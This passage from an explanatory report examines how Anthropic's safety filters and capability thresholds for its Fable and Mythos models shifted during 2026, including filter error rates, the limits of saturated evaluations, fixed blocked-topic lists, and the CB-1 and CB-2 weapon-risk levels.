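In July and August, Anthropic gave a figure only for the kind of error it was trying to reduce. The September result for harmful requests, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, is reassuring. But because the filter got the top score, the test can't show how much harder the examples would have to be before the filter failed. The examples also cover only the kinds of harm Anthropic thought to include. The Fable 5.2 product page gives no rate for either kind of error and refers readers to that model's system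 card for safety results.

Outsiders could measure part of the drift by putting the same questions to every version. The medical questions that Okonkwo and colleagues used would be a good start, since their results predate the August update. Some questions should stay private so that a company cannot adjust its filter to pass them. The testers would also need dangerous questions, such as BioTIER's.

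### A fixed list and a better model

Even if Anthropic never changed its list of blocked topics, the abilities the list covers would change as its models improved. In Anthropic's tests, nearly 50% of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets, whereas 10% to 15% is typical in protein design. Blocking "molecular design" therefore restricts a more powerful ability than it would in a weaker model, and each harmful request the filter misses could do more damage. For this reason, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity, even while it reduced false positives.

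Other entries on the list become less important when competitors catch up. For example, weaker models could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. A fixed list may therefore be too lenient about new abilities and too strict about old ones. It can also omit a danger, as a list written before the recent cryptographic discoveries might have done.

How much users lose when a request is blocked also depends on which model answers instead. Blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June but to the newer Opus 5 by August, so biologists probably lost less. Blocked cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in November. Meanwhile, Anthropic's Mythos models improved on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 61.7% for version 5.1 to 76.3% for version 5.2, so security researchers without verified access were falling further behind those who had it.

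Anthropic also assesses a model's capabilities before deciding what safeguards it needs. A model reaches the company's CB-1 level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1, so it kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1.

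Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a test in which teams worked on difficult scientific problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its decision.

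If a company compares each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements, none of which seems to require stricter rules, can add up to a large one. Setting a numerical limit in advance would help, though a single number could miss important abilities. The limit can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. A revised threshold may be better than the old one, but Anthropic would need to test new models against both to show whether the models or the standard had changed.
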